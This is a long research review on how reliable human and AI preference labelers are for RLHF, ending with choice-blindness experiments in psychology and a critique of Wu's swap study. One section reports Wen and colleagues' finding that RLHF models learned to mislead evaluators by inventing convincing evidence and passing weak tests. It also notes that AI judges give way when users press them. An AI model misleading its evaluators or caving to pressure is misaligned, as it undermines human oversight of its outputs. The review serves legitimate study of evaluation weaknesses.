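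In the researchers' comparison, the two styles differed by only about eight responses, and the researchers could probably recognize the styles because they had designed them. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. Haste may explain part of the gap. The pay was £0.60 per pair of responses, a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that people typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

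In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied more skilled evaluators. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. A language model had picked one of the answers and argued for it. Another ten evaluators, all computer science or electronic engineering students, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged output from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

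| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the correctness of the output. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. Collecting more judgments like these would tend to reinforce the wrong answer.

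The evaluators kept up their effort in both conditions. The readers used their full three minutes each time, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). After RLHF, the reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tried. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

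However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only that setting and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

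The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It does less to weaken the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers when the arguments were more persuasive, even though they did have the passages.

### Noticing an error but not counting it

Labelers can also notice an error and decide it matters less than the developer thinks. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group rate the quality of 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they chose, while another group marked ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

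The first group may have missed the factual errors, or seen them and not minded, and their ratings would be the same either way. The error-checking group also rated quality, and their ratings tracked the errors more closely. Inattention may therefore explain some of the first group's leniency, but the checklist could also have changed what people thought a good response was.

Even a specific question doesn't guarantee that labelers apply the intended criterion. Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but no more likely than any other to contradict itself or get facts wrong. Labelers rated it below the other response over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, even though they were told to judge each kind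 of error separately. They seem to have formed an overall impression first, which then influenced how they judged specific errors.

Quality ratings also rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Labelers may favor confidence, as they favor length and agreement in existing datasets, but better responses may simply sound more confident.

### Effects of the question and the screen

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. In the experiment, 77 crowdworkers scored chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw a reference reply with a score of 100.

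When people gave both scores on one screen, the average was 72.9 with the reference and 58.9 without it. When each score had its own screen, the averages were 69.0 and 61.3. Separating the questions therefore reduced the effect of the reference from 14 points to about 8.

The anchor also changed how much people agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Layout | Readability, no anchor → anchor | Coherence, no anchor → anchor |
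|---|---|---|
| Both scores on one screen | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| One score per screen | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.15 → 0.73 |

Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons, but there are no true scores to show whether the ratings became more accurate. The reference may have helped people understand the scale, or it may have pulled everyone toward the same number. The effect on preference labels could also be small, because raising the scores of both responses equally doesn't change which one ranks higher.

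The order of the responses could matter more for preference labels, but the clearest evidence comes from AI judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

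Comparable experiments on human preference labelers are hard to find. If people favor one position, randomizing the order turns that bias into noise. Suppose every labeler adds one point to whichever response comes first. With random order, a true gap of 1 looks like a gap of about 0.8, but the better response still wins more than half the time.

### Fatigue and time pressure

The evidence on fatigue is weak. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people as they labeled the sentiment of texts in batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. Fatigue could explain this, but so could differences between the texts, because the study had no comparison group that took breaks.

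*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) randomly assigned annotators to three preference formats. It reports that quality declined by 0.08 per hour with either-or choices, 0.06 with a five-point scale and 0.03 with its own format. Each group had only five people, too few to separate the effect of the format from differences between individuals. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a labeler's state could systematically distort labels.

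Wen and colleagues fixed their time limits instead of varying them, so their study can't show how much time pressure contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and finishing one in three minutes would mean reading more than 1,000 words a minute. The benchmark's correct answers come from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that time and voting help, but those groups didn't see a language model's arguments for the wrong answer.

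Agreement between annotators is also a poor measure of how carefully they worked. In the anchoring study, participants who finished faster than average generally agreed with each other more than slower ones did. This doesn't show that working faster makes people more consistent, because participants chose their own pace.

### Practice, evidence and AI assistance

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, run at Google DeepMind. In the first wave, 475 people checked whether sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time, and majority voting raised this to 80.6%. In a later wave from the same pool, whose members had practiced on similar tasks, individuals were right 82.7% of the time. Practice probably caused the improvement, but the researchers didn't assign who practiced, and more capable people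 may have been more likely to return.

Between those waves, the researchers divided people into ten groups averaging 72 members and gave nine of the groups different kinds of AI help. The results cover 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time. Showing people search results and quotations from sources raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

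Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters, even though they saw an on-screen warning that the AI could be mistaken. Among the more practiced raters in the last wave, the quotations no longer helped, and the fullest display, with the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered overall accuracy.

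*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found similar reliance on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

In preference data, showing every labeler the same wrong verdict could create a shared bias, which majority voting wouldn't remove.

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface on actual preference choices. The interface uses GPT-4 to break each response into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar claims in the two responses. Each of 160 crowdworkers compared five pairs from HH-RLHF with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the original labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one, and each comparison took an average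 of 18 seconds longer with the new interface.

Shi and colleagues call this an improvement in accuracy, but a careful reader should sometimes disagree with HH-RLHF's labels. The study also used only ten pairs and can't separate the effect of the interface from that of the extra 18 seconds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the design is poorly suited to judging tone or style, so it may lead people to judge claims when the developer wanted them to judge the whole response.

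More practice and better access to evidence therefore seem to reduce missed errors, and separate screens reduced anchoring. To learn the developer's criterion, labelers still need instruction about what to value, which is a more contentious form of help.

### Steering labelers toward the algorithm's assumptions

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes they do, instead of changing the algorithm to fit people.

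Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The usual assumption is that people prefer the path that collects more points, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Another is that they prefer the path with less "regret", meaning that its decisions lose fewer points relative to the best possible play.

The two assumptions can predict opposite choices. Suppose the goal is ten moves away and worth 50 points, each move subtracts one point, and each coin adds one. One path goes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. The other goes three moves toward the goal, for a total of −3. If people judge by points collected, they should choose the first path 88% of the time. But the first path ends 13 moves from the goal and the second ends seven moves from it, so the vehicle can finish with at most 36 points after the first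 and 40 after the second. If people judge by regret, they should choose the second path 98% of the time.

The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, then tried several methods of influencing their choices. The table shows which methods shifted choices by a statistically significant amount compared with a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward points collected | Shift toward lower regret |
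|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes | No |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and those participants reported more trouble focusing. People's choices without training were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for a shift.

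Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended up. The question moved choices significantly toward the regret model, which was not the target model.

The case for steering labelers is that it changes how they express a goal without changing the goal. A reward model that assumes the wrong thing about how people choose will learn the wrong reward even from labelers who make no mistakes. Unsteered labels don't necessarily reflect people's own judgment either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI, sometimes going against their own judgment to teach it a norm.

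The researchers know the game's true reward, so they could also test whether steering improves the data. They trained a reward model on each group's choices and checked how often it led to near-optimal play. They judged that steering helped in seven of the eight comparisons in the table.

The exception was training people to judge by points collected, which made their choices fit the assumed model significantly better, but the reward learned from those choices produced near-optimal play less often than the control group's did. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what choices based on points collected can reveal about the reward. When people trained on regret switched games, their choices fit the regret model no better than the control group's, but the reward learned from them was more useful. Choices that fit the model better are therefore not always better training data.

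A developer working with language models usually has no true reward to check the labels against. If labelers learn to prefer whichever response has more citations, they will agree more often and the reward model will predict their choices better, even if many of the citations are false. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether labels measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. It makes sense to establish this before trying to steer labelers, too.

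Steering is easiest to defend when the developer can state the criterion and check it separately. Asking labelers which response contains fewer false claims narrows the task, but fact-checkers can test whether the new labels are better. There is no such check for helpfulness, and training everyone to interpret "helpful" the same way may hide disagreements that the developer needs to know about. The direct results also come from a game with known scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction between their preference models largely disappears when people judge single responses, as they do in most language-model training. They expect their approach to be more useful for longer tasks.

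## Choice blindness and related findings in psychology

Most experiments on labelers change what people see before they judge. Psychologists have also changed what people see afterwards, by secretly replacing the option a person chose with the one they rejected. Many people don't object and go on to give reasons for a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness. Wu has tested it with AI responses, but most of the evidence comes from experiments with faces, food and political opinions. Psychologists still disagree about how many of the people who accept a swap have failed to notice it.

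### The original experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Each person judged 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a hidden second card and sleight of hand to give the participant the face they had rejected. The switch took about two seconds.

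The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. That left 354 swaps, of which participants noticed 46 (13%) at the time. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and invited anyone who had suspected something to pick out the swapped faces. Counting every such claim, including those from people who also picked unswapped faces, brought the total to 26% at most. These later reports depended heavily on prompting, since the first interview question, about whether anything had seemed odd, produced only one additional detection.

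Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but even when the two faces looked very different, they noticed no more than 27% of them at the time.

Independent raters compared the reasons people gave for choosing swapped and unswapped faces, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some reasons for swapped faces fit only the face in the participant's hand, such as dark hair when the woman originally chosen was blonde. Others fit only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the participant's hand looked solemn. Many were too general to link to either face. So some people were inventing reasons on the spot, while others still remembered something about the face they had picked.

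The experiment builds on a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people have little direct knowledge of why they do things. In one of their studies, people comparing four identical pairs of stockings preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. This kind of pattern shows that the group's explanations left something out but not which individuals were wrong, whereas a swap can show that a particular person's explanation is false. Hall, Johansson and colleagues present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006).

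### Missed changes and missed gorillas

Choice blindness is named after change blindness, the failure to notice that something has changed. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin (1998), a researcher stopped passersby to ask for directions. Two people carrying a door walked between the researcher and each passerby, and a different researcher took the first one's place. Eight of the 15 passersby did not notice that they were talking to someone else.

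Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on another task. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last one. Twenty missed it, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Cognitive blindness is a convenient term for all three. The radiologists could have seen the gorilla without remembering anything, but they were busy with a search. People in the face experiment had no competing task, and could notice a swap only by comparing the face in front of them with their memory of the one they chose. Choice blindness is therefore more like change blindness, except that the person has just evaluated and chosen the thing that changes.

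Johansson and colleagues left open whether the two have the same cause. People might not take in enough detail while choosing, might forget it within seconds, or might never make the comparison. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. People also seem to judge whether an outcome is theirs partly by what they did to get it. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action.

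### From jam to politics

Faces are hard to describe and easy to confuse, so Hall, Johansson and colleagues then tested choices between foods in *Magic at the marketplace* (2010). At a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket, 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. After each choice, they tasted or smelled the chosen sample again and explained why they liked it. The jars had a lid at each end and a different sample in each half, so an experimenter could swap the samples by turning the jars over. Shoppers noticed about 14% of swaps at once. They detected swaps more often for the least similar pairs than for the most similar ones, but even with cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam they detected no more than half.

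*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment that secretly reversed statements on a survey form. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants then read out and explained some of their answers, including two reversed ones. About 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, as judged unanimously by three raters who didn't know that view.

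Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. They asked 160 voters about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, a researcher secretly filled in a second form that favored the other side and stuck it over the original answers. The voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, usually saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

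| What people judged | Swaps noticed at the time | Including later or indirect signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | up to 26% |
| Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |
| Election issues | 22% | – |

For the shoppers, the last column uses a broad definition of detection, which includes anyone who said that the second sample tasted or smelled different, for example stronger or sweeter. The researchers didn't always count detections in the same way, so small differences between rows mean little. Other researchers have also found the effect with voices, objects that people touch, and eyewitness identifications.

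In the moral survey, people were more likely to catch a reversal if they had given an extreme answer, though they still missed 31% of reversals when they had originally answered 1 or 9. Stronger views may explain the difference, but reversing an extreme answer also moves it further along the scale, and the survey can't separate the two effects. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals, and neither were voters who called themselves politically certain.

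Evidence is mixed on whether people catch more swaps when they care about the outcome. Half of the supermarket shoppers knew that they would get the product they chose as a gift. In the tea test, these shoppers caught only 20% of swaps, compared with 46% for the others, although the researchers had expected the gift to make them more attentive. The gift made no difference for jam. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also reports that personal relevance doesn't change the effect. In another experiment, though, children who chose between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps.

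### Trust in the experimenter

People don't expect researchers to hand them the wrong photograph. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested whether this trust makes people less likely to detect a swap. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking one of seven buttons. Six buttons named reasons, such as the eyes or the mouth, and the seventh was labeled "I chose the other card".

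After the first of three swaps, some students saw a fake Windows error and went to get help. An actor playing a researcher either fixed the problem confidently or admitted that he lacked the skills to do so. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked the seventh button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

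The effect also appeared when the cue came before the experiment. In a second study, an actor in the waiting room praised or disparaged the laboratory. Students who had heard it disparaged caught 25% of the first swaps, and the others caught none. A third study, with 442 people online, varied only the welcome message and also found a difference in how often people caught the first swap.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a vague signal that something is wrong, and that people report it only if the signal passes a threshold. Doubts about the researchers would lower the threshold. A lower threshold should also make people report more swaps that never happened, and in the second and third studies they reported slightly more.

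The first study fits this explanation less well. Detection over the two later swaps averaged 37% after the incompetent researcher and 13% after the competent one. If the signals follow bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold alone would raise false reports from the competent group's 1.5% to about 8%, but the incompetent group's rate was only 2.2%. The groups had fewer than 30 people each, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that distrust also made people look more carefully.

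An explicit warning may do less than a bad impression to help people notice swaps. Marchant and colleagues cite an eyewitness experiment in which warning people that errors might occur had no significant effect on how many swaps they caught, though it may have helped them respond faster.

### Noticing without saying so

Participants can notice a swap without reporting it, which Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) call covert detection. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this objection in 2006, and the 2025 paper, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tests it directly.

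In their first experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of color photographs and guessed which had scored higher in a photography contest. After eight of their 30 choices, a computer showed them the picture they hadn't chosen, and they had five seconds to look at it before explaining their choice. They reported 56% of the swaps aloud. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps, showed them all 30 pairs and asked which ones the computer had swapped. Participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't clearly reported (83%), and rarely picked a pair that the computer hadn't swapped.

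Ten people reported none of the swaps during the experiment. All ten said afterwards that they had noticed, and nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of the people who reported only some swaps had thought they might have pressed the wrong key.

The second experiment, like the original study, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, and its results were much less clear. The 23 participants reported 60% of swaps aloud, but later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported (29%). They also wrongly picked about 9% of the unswapped pairs, so some of the 20 were probably guesses.

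Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 66% of the unreported swaps. Most of those cases come from the color photographs. With faces, people also failed to identify most of the unreported swaps afterwards. They may never have noticed them, or they may have noticed but been unable to recall which of 30 unfamiliar faces had been involved. The memory test can also overestimate how many swaps people noticed, because people who learn about the swaps afterwards can sometimes work out which pictures must have been wrong.

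Grassi and colleagues also measured pupil size, since pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, even when the person said nothing, which they take as further evidence of covert detection. But in the face experiment, pupils also widened on swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had earlier found wider pupils on unreported swaps too, and attributed them to mental effort without awareness of the swap. Grassi and colleagues also never showed people a rejected picture without presenting it as their choice, so the picture itself could have caused part of the widening.

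In these computer experiments, participants could easily blame the computer for a wrong picture. Grassi and colleagues also expect silent noticing in face-to-face experiments, where objecting can mean accusing the researcher of a mistake or a trick, but they didn't test this. Defenders of choice blindness point to how people react when they learn about the swap. In the original study, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed such a swap, and many were astonished to learn that it had happened. Hall and colleagues add that correcting a survey answer is easy and not embarrassing, since everyone occasionally misreads a form. In the study by Marchant and colleagues, the seventh button made objecting as easy as giving a reason, yet the students who saw no error message used it for only 18% of swaps.

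Detection rates depend on how reports are collected. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which the rate was 33% normally and 80% when an interviewer first helped people recall how they had made their choice. Low rates are therefore better evidence that people rarely object than that they rarely notice, or rarely could notice.

### Preferences built while answering

Psychologists studied constructed preferences long before they studied choice blindness. Some of the best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. One bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average.

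Many people choose the safer of two bets like these, yet many of them put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the amount. If people had a fixed ranking of the two bets, their choices and prices should both reflect it.

Choice blindness adds to this older research on how questions shape answers by showing that the recorded answer can change the person's view afterwards. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues reported that swaps affected later choices, and that people became more favorable to the face they had originally rejected. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), by Strandberg and colleagues, proposes that this happens because people treat their own survey responses as evidence of what they think and infer reasons for them. In that research, false feedback led Americans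 to see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily.

The Swedish election study measured the same kind of change. Voters marked their intention on a 100-point scale before and after discussing their answers. Those whose answers had been altered moved an average of 16 points toward the side the altered form favored, while the others moved less than two. Hall and colleagues report that 48% of the first group were willing to consider switching coalitions, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 10% switched sides, and another 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided. The second measurement came within the same session, and the researchers then explained the trick, so the study can't show how anyone would have voted.

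Some studies have not reproduced these later effects. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina and found no change in their voting intentions. Participants were less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't objected to them. Grassi and colleagues list that study and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) as exceptions to the reports of lasting preference change. They suspect that people whose preferences do shift have knowingly changed their minds or forgotten their first choice.

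Accepted swaps are also a biased sample. People are more likely to accept a swap when their preference is weak, and weak preferences are more likely to change anyway. A fair test has to compare everyone who received false feedback with everyone who didn't, as in the Swedish voting study.

Hall and colleagues consider using choice blindness to test whether an opinion is real, so that an opinion would fail if the person who expressed it defended the opposite a minute later. They are reluctant to adopt this test, under which about half of the views their participants expressed on prominent moral issues would not count as attitudes. Blaming the rating scale instead would cast doubt on most surveys, and it wouldn't explain why people argued so coherently for the reversed position. Hall and colleagues also offer a more favorable interpretation, which is that people are more open to other views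 on difficult questions than their ratings suggest.

Accepting a swap doesn't show that the first answer was arbitrary. The Swedish voters whose answers nobody altered gave almost the same voting intention twice. A stable preference can still change when people see convincing evidence that they chose something else.

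## Testing preference labelers and AI judges for choice blindness

Wu trained reward models on flipped labels and, in the same paper, tested whether labelers and AI judges notice when their choices are swapped. Crowdworkers rarely objected when Wu presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Most AI judges objected when a user misstated their choice, but they usually gave way when the user urged them to reconsider. Wu concludes that how developers ask for preferences shapes the signal used in RLHF, and that neither people nor models can detect this.

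In the experiment on people, Wu swapped the responses after the workers had chosen. A labeling system normally stores a choice as soon as the labeler makes it, so an unnoticed swap doesn't show that the stored label was wrong.

### Swapping a labeler's choice

Wu recruited 50 participants through Prolific, an online platform for finding people to take part in studies, and described the task as evaluating AI responses. Each participant compared 20 pairs, drawn at random from 300 that Wu had selected from the HH-RLHF test set. Each comparison began in the ordinary way. The participant saw a conversation with two possible responses side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better.

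On ten of the 20 comparisons, a second page appeared after 0.8 seconds. It showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. Workers couldn't paste text, and the page rejected reasons that were too short or repetitive.

Six of these pages showed the response the worker had chosen, and four showed the one they had rejected. The pages left out the other response and the letters A and B, so workers could notice a swap only by remembering which response they had picked.

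The 50 workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of them never objected. The rate is slightly lower than the 13% that Johansson and colleagues recorded for immediate objections when they swapped faces.

### What the workers wrote

Wu also had AI raters compare each written reason with both responses, to see which one the worker was describing:

| What the reason referred to | Swaps | Share |
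|---|---|---|
| Worker said this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| The response the worker had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

One worker explained that the response "went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true of the response the worker had picked but not of the one on the page. The worker was evidently remembering the original choice. Workers like this one may not have reread the page, since they had read both responses moments earlier, or they may have noticed the wrong text and taken it for a glitch. In either case, their reasons support their original labels.

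Only the 21% resemble the best-known cases of choice blindness, in which people defend the option they turned down. One of these workers praised a clear list of steps that appeared only in the rejected response. The largest group wrote comments that could apply to almost any response, such as "Good response. I like it".

The vague reasons may have nothing to do with the swaps. The workers also wrote 300 reasons for choices that Wu hadn't swapped, but Wu describes classifying only the reasons from swapped trials. Classifying the others would show how often people write vague reasons when their choices haven't been swapped.

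### Why an unnoticed swap is not a wrong label

In the standard process that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, nobody shows annotators their choice again and asks them to defend it. If a developer had trained a reward model on the 1,000 choices Wu's workers made, the swaps wouldn't have directly changed any of the 200 labels involved.

The share of missed swaps doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. Suppose one group of labelers reads carefully and always picks the better response, and another clicks at random. If both groups forget their choices within a second and don't expect a trick, both will miss nearly every swap, even though the first group's labels are excellent and the second's are worthless.

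A worker might let a swap pass for several reasons, with different implications for the label:

| Why the worker didn't object | What it implies about the label | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot which response they had chosen | Little, since the judgment may have been sound | Show both responses again and ask which one they chose |
| Hardly preferred either response | The label is close to a coin toss | Ask for the same comparison again later |
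| Noticed but said nothing | Little | Reveal the trick and ask which choices it affected |
| Never read the responses properly | The label may be random | Include pairs with an obvious winner |

Weak preferences could explain some of the missed swaps. In the second test, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response 68% of the time. This could happen if 36% of their choices were firm and the other 64% were random, since half of the random choices would match by chance. If Wu's workers were equally consistent, weak preferences could account for at most 64 of the 91 swaps missed in every 100. But the workers may have been less consistent, because they judged strangers' conversations, while participants in the other study judged answers to their own questions.

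Wu's argument that politeness doesn't explain unreported swaps relies on *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* by Remington, White and colleagues (2024). They reasoned that if people stay silent because of social pressure, autistic adults should report more swaps, since they tend to be less susceptible to it. In their experiment, 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic adults chose between faces on a computer, which swapped the chosen face for another on a fifth of trials. The two groups caught swaps at similar rates.

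In their abstract, Remington and colleagues conclude that social demands don't influence choice blindness. On their research center's website, they say only that it doesn't seem to be "a solely social phenomenon". This weaker claim fits the evidence better, because a comparison of 37 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

Marchant and colleagues found that people report more swaps when they have reason to doubt the researchers' competence. They also cite several studies in which personality measures, such as compliance and the desire to make a good impression, did not predict who catches swaps. Trust may therefore affect reporting more than politeness does. An online worker has nobody to embarrass, but can easily assume that the page is right and that they clicked on the wrong response.

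Remington and colleagues also found evidence against treating missed swaps as a measure of weak preference. When participants saw the same faces again, the autistic group changed their choices more often, even though both groups had caught swaps at about the same rate. If people missed swaps mainly because their preferences were weak, the group with less stable choices should have missed more.

Labelers might be much better at noticing swaps if they knew that swaps could happen. Johansson and colleagues, quoted by Marchant and colleagues, had "no doubt" that most participants in the 2005 experiment would have spotted the manipulations if their task had been to detect them.

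Missed swaps could still harm preference data. If a software bug recorded the wrong winner, asking labelers to confirm the recorded choice would be a poor safeguard, because Wu's results suggest that most of them would confirm it. Developers who train models on written explanations as well as choices would have a similar problem if the explanations described the wrong response. Accepting a swap might also change a labeler's later choices, as Johansson and colleagues found with faces, but Wu didn't test this.

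### How far to trust the 91%

Wu's workers may not have cared much about many of the choices. They agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with HH-RLHF's labels about 63% of the time. If the workers and the original labelers made independent mistakes at the same rate, 56.1% agreement would mean each group got about a third of the pairs wrong. Low agreement could also mean that many pairs had no clear winner.

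Some of the responses may have been very similar. Wu required the two texts to differ by more than 10% in character edits, so two 300-character responses could qualify with just over 30 edits. Shoppers in the jam experiment missed more swaps when the samples were alike. On the other hand, Wu used responses of 50 to 500 characters, which should be easier to remember than the answers of several hundred words that labelers often compare.

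The definition of detection also raises the 91% figure. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker stated explicitly that the response on the page wasn't the one they had selected. If the worker wrote only that it was a poor answer, Wu counted the swap as undetected. Someone who criticizes a response they supposedly just chose may be objecting to the swap indirectly, so 91% is better treated as an upper limit on the share of swaps that workers failed to notice.

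Two AI raters applied this definition and agreed on every case. Wu argues that the task was simple text matching, unlike the complex judgments on which the paper criticizes AI judges. That is reasonable for explicit objections, but deciding which response a reason describes is harder. Four AI raters made the first classification, and Wu checked it manually. Three more AI raters then reviewed the group whose reasons seemed to describe the swapped response, and Wu reclassified 13 cases. If all 13 left that group, they were nearly a quarter of its original 55 cases. Wu acknowledges that having humans validate a sample would increase confidence in the results.

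A less important problem is that Wu's 95% interval for missed swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, treats the 200 trials as independent. Each worker contributed four trials, and people who catch one swap are more likely to catch another. Marchant and colleagues allowed for differences between participants by giving each one a separate baseline in their analysis.

All 18 detections came from 11 of Wu's workers. The other 39 detected no swaps, compared with about 34 expected if the trials had been independent. Allowing for this clustering widens the margin of error from about four percentage points to five or six, depending on how the detections were distributed among the 11 workers, but the large majority of swaps would still have gone unreported.

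Wu also reports a large effect size of 0.96, which is what comparing 91% with 50% gives. But nothing suggests that people without choice blindness would miss half of all swaps, so the effect size adds no information beyond the 91%.

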